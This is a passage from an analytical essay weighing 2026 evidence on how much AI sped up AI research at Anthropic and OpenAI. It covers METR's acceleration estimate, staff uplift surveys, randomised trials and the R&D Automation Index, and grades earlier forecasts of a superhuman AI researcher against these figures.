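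Under Greenblatt's rule and his split between research and larger training runs, a 1.7-fold gain in overall progress requires a researcher uplift of about 3.7. Kokotajlo's August numbers implied an uplift of only 2.5 for coding alone by mid-November. In his version of the full model, the chance of such a large acceleration by then was less than 4%, and it was even lower in the other forecasters' versions.

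The forecasters tried several ways of incorporating the new figure.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Steady growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's reported levels of automation | late 2027 |
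| Trend in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from keeping only the simulations that agree with METR's estimate, which are fewer than one in 25 even in the most aggressive version of the model. If the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moves later again, because those that remain have slower growth. This method keeps the model's structure, but the model had just made a bad prediction, and an error that large could also mean that the structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

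The other methods avoid that problem, but several depend on Anthropic's reports about itself. METR's estimate is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later came to think that more computing power for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is a different use of the same chips. Under Greenblatt's rule, computing power for experiments could explain a 1.9-fold pace by itself only if it were nearly seven times its level on the old trend. A smaller increase could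 still explain part of the gain, in which case AI contributed less than METR guessed.

Tadepalli also objects to forecasts that go beyond research. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, and progress in other fields may have to wait for data from those fields. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the earlier dates are a move in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

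As with the time horizon, a single assumption can shift the new forecasts by more than a year. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a model, derived from the November update, that divides research taste into two skills. One is judging which results from small experiments will hold at full scale, which AI can practise because later experiments reveal the answer. The other is judging whether a measured improvement has real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model forecasts that it will match top experts across the board in June 2027. If it learns the harder skill at a sixth of that rate, the date is February 2029.

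## What was measured once scores passed 90%

Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview, the first model with a reported score above 90%, when the company announced it in spring 2026. Their experience with it and the pace of progress over the next half year provide a first test of the forecasts. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which chose what to measure and often used their own models to measure it.

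### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts the lines merged into production that its software can trace to Claude. The untraced lines include some that Claude wrote and some from programs that generate code automatically, so people probably wrote well under 20%. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code, but neither figure is a share of working time.

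Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed. A Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. For the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. This rate can also change when people ask for different things.

To test models' judgement, the company picked 129 moments in research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A Claude model that knew how the session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time. At those rates, people would have to take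 a wrong turn about two thirds of the time for Mythos Preview to win half of all comparisons.

Claude does much better when someone has already built a way to score the answer. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of how reliably a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the lowest and highest results they thought possible in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized commercial models.

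In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the two levels that matter most, AL3 and AL4. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

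*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Any bias in Claude's favour may have affected the February and August figures alike. But most of the work is at AL3, so a slightly looser standard for AL4 could have moved a lot of it into AL4. The tasks also reflect what people chose to do in July, when they already had AI, rather than the work they did before.

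Turning these levels into a share of time requires a guess about how much human time each level saves. Suppose the index weights tasks by how long they used to take, AL4 work now needs a tenth of the old human time, and work below AL3 takes as long as before. With 26% of the work at AL4, 64% at AL3 and 10% below, the result depends almost entirely on how much human time AL3 work still needs.

| Human time that AL3 work still needs | Human time left overall | Speed-up |
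|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 1.6× |
| 50% | 45% | 2.2× |
| 25% | 29% | 3.5× |

If AL4 work needed no supervision, the middle figure would rise only from 2.2 to 2.4. The headline figure of 26% is therefore less useful for estimating the researchers' speed than the time they spend directing Claude on everything else. Anthropic has not published that time.

That month, OpenAI similarly announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. The term means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. An AI classifier decided whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates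 generally rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

An agent that needs one correction during a half-day task can still save most of the half day, so the interventions do not refute the claim. But these successes differ from the ones used to calculate METR's time horizons, where models work alone. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. These tasks are probably harder to check than average, and AI tends to do worse on tasks that are hard to check.

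By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. This ratio doesn't imply an uplift of 3.1 or 4.1, because an agent may spend hours on something that a person would have done in minutes or not at all. High-level planning still made up a tiny part of the text that agents produced. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so OpenAI can't say how much of the rise came from AI.

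### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because chance decides when AI can be used. METR ran its first one from February to June 2025. The 16 developers were slower with AI but felt faster. They listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

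| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| Ten of the same developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

Both later intervals include zero, so the second trial alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger than measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept that restriction.

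A simple example shows how far this can distort the result. Suppose AI makes a developer five times as fast at tasks that used to fill 40% of the week, and 5% faster at the rest. If the developer keeps all of the first kind out of the trial, METR measures a speed-up of 1.05. The speed-up for the whole week is

1 / (0.4/5 + 0.6/1.05) = 1.54

METR believes that the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the people missing from the trial include the heaviest users of AI, who most resemble researchers at an AI company. Time had also become harder to measure, because some developers ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while waiting for one to finish.

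In November 2026 METR piloted a study design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which all participants had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

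The pilot had no group without AI, so it measures the gain from a newer model, not the total uplift. That gain is large for four months. Kokotajlo estimated in August that uplift was 2 and had been growing with a doubling time of five months, which implies that coders should have become only about 1.2 times as fast between the two releases. However, a script's running time is very easy to check, and AI companies have used similar tasks to test their models for years, so the difference between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 may be much smaller on research with vaguer goals.

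### What staff report about their own speed

Surveys are easier to run than trials, and they give higher numbers. Kwa mentions a METR survey in which a wide range of engineers and researchers estimated their own uplift at about 2 on average. Anthropic's staff reported about 4.

Anthropic says its figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Forecasters have described this figure in several ways. Lifland and colleagues cite an April survey with a geometric mean of 4 as evidence about coding uplift. Cunningham and colleagues apply a fourfold gain to engineers.

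The two figures probably come from the same poll. Anthropic explained its method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April, and that would explain the later date. The median and geometric mean would also match if the answers were spread symmetrically on a log scale, for example if as many people said 2 as said 8, with 4 in the middle. It matters more that the question asked about people's output, which makes the answer closer to a researcher uplift than to a coding uplift. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and only coding became four times as fast, Cobb-Douglas would give a researcher uplift of only 2. Coding would have to become 16 times as fast to produce a researcher uplift of 4 on its own.

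Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's use of a similar survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and pointed to its own evidence that people find it hard to judge such effects.

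In October 2026, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had given them quickly in informal Slack polls and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

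Even biased answers can show a trend if the bias stays the same. Reported uplift rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, so the gain (uplift minus 1) grew from 3 to 11. That is a doubling about every 3.7 months, faster than the five months Kokotajlo had assumed. But the two polls may have asked different questions of different people, and nobody knows whether the bias stayed the same. Someone who has not written code by hand for a year has little basis for guessing how long the work would take by hand.

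### Whether progress itself sped up

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of producing a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress, and that the gain came mainly in engineering and much less in research judgement. Kwa points out that the company has not published the method behind this statement. In August Anthropic still held that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

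The estimates rose quickly that autumn. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) METR's investigation then gave 1.9, which was higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

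METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It also interviewed about 15 employees. The result depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Given all the evidence, METR considered values from 1.3 to 3 possible.

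The 1.9 figure may be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which AI improves fastest. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than in that period, the acceleration falls to about 1.6. METR also thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025 than a year later.

Public data for the whole industry show much less of a change. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The table below uses Epoch's scores to compare Anthropic with the industry. It starts with Claude 3 Opus, which led both groups in early 2024, and splits the data at the best model each group had in early October 2025. It ends either with the June 2026 record or at the end of July, when no newer model had beaten that record.

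| Released models | Points a year before October 2025 | Points a year to the June 2026 record | Points a year to the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 (1.7×) | 18.6 (1.4×) |
| All companies | 14.8 | 18.2 (1.2×) | 15.0 (1.0×) |

Anthropic's released models did improve faster, by a factor not far below METR's, but this was partly because the company was catching up. In September 2025 its best model was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took first place. A company can catch up by adopting methods its rivals already know, even if research as a whole isn't speeding up. METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, fits this explanation.

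The industry's steady trend is not strong evidence against an acceleration either. Epoch's intervals extend about three points on each side of the newest models' scores. An error of up to three points in Fable 5's score alone could put the industry's ratio anywhere between 0.9 and 1.5, instead of 1.2. A steady trend is also consistent with a growing contribution from AI, because progress would otherwise slow down as ideas get harder to find. The largest gains in METR's data come from models that Anthropic trained between July and October and did not release, so they cannot appear in Epoch's list.

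Demirer and colleagues found that, outside the AI companies, much of the gain in code never reached a finished release. A similar loss seems to occur between what Anthropic's staff report and what the company achieves. If METR's guess about AI's part in the acceleration is right, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the staff were 12 times as productive, Greenblatt's rule would make R&D 3.9 times as fast and overall progress almost three times as fast. For the rule to give 1.7 instead, its labour exponent would have to be about 0.29 rather than 0.55. Greenblatt considers a value of 0.3 somewhat plausible, so the staff could be right if computing power limits research more than his central estimate assumes. The simpler explanation is that they overestimate their gains, but the data so far don't show which explanation is correct.

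### Grading the forecasts

Jurkovic's forecasts concern software progress, while METR measured progress in capabilities from all causes. If computing power for training grew no faster than before, and software accounted for two thirds of progress in the earlier period, as Greenblatt assumes for R&D, then

software speed-up = (overall speed-up − 1/3) × 3/2

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used an overall speed-up from AI of 1.2 for May 2026, shortly after the first score above 90%. The table converts this and the later figures.

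| Estimate | Overall progress | Software progress |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, effect of AI | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| October 2026, effect of AI | 1.7× | 2.1× |
| October 2026, all causes | 1.9× | 2.35× |
| October 2026, other companies' models included | 1.4× | 1.6× |

Jurkovic's first forecast, that software progress would be at least 2.5 times as fast, was wrong for the months in which models passed 90%. By the formula, that pace would have doubled overall progress, and Anthropic said in April that it was well short of a doubling. The forecast looks better by October, because the 95% interval for METR's estimate of 1.9 translates into software progress between 1.75 and 3.7 times as fast, which includes 2.5. Strictly speaking, Jurkovic's condition was a score of 90% on the full SWE-bench, which models may not be able to reach honestly.

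The revised forecast from December 2024 was that software progress would be 1.25 times as fast when models reached 90% on Verified. This is close to the estimate for May, but that estimate is a judgement by forecasters, and the true figure could easily have been 1.1 or 1.5. By October, a figure of 1.25 was almost certainly too low for Anthropic, though it may still have been about right for companies that used AI less. Jurkovic also expected the score 11 months earlier than it came. If models had reached 90% in May 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown, even a 25% gain would probably have been too much to expect.

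Forecasts of the share of work automated are harder to grade because the result depends on what "automated" means. Amdahl's law gives one possible reading. Estimates of researcher uplift around mid-2026 include Greenblatt's 1.7, the average of 2 in METR's survey, and Kwa's 2.5.

| Researcher uplift | Share automated if AI helps with nothing else | Share automated if people also do the rest 1.3 times as fast |
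|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 41% | 24% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 48% |

Every value in the table is above the 15% in Jurkovic's revised forecast, and most are near or above the 40% in his first. On this reading, his first forecast was better on the share of work, and his revised forecast was better on the speed of progress. If so, the first forecast went wrong mainly in inferring the speed of progress from the share of work, because it made too little allowance for scarce computing power.

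The index Anthropic published in September leads to a different grade. If only work that AI leads counts as automated, the share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. It was therefore far below 40% when scores passed 90%, and may have been close to 15%. Jurkovic wrote about work that "can be automated", which could also include tasks that AI was able to do but people still did. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much time its researchers spend on each kind of task and a comparable record from 2024.

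AI 2027 used a different benchmark, forecasting that AI would make algorithmic progress 5 to 60% faster than in 2024 by the time models saturated RE-Bench. The estimate of 30% for May 2026 falls in the middle of that range, and the estimate for October, a little over 100%, is well above it. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on when a model reached the saturation score, an average of 1.5. The highest published average, from February 2026, is 1.27. The forecast was about right if saturation came in spring, but too low if it came as late as October.

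In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that events overall were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. In November, Zvi read METR's result as putting the acceleration of AI research several months ahead of the scenario. The August figure averages many predictions, including some about revenue and public attention, while Zvi considered only the speed-up of AI research. That part of the scenario had been behind schedule in August because the forecasters had lowered their estimates of how much AI was helping with research when the scenario began.
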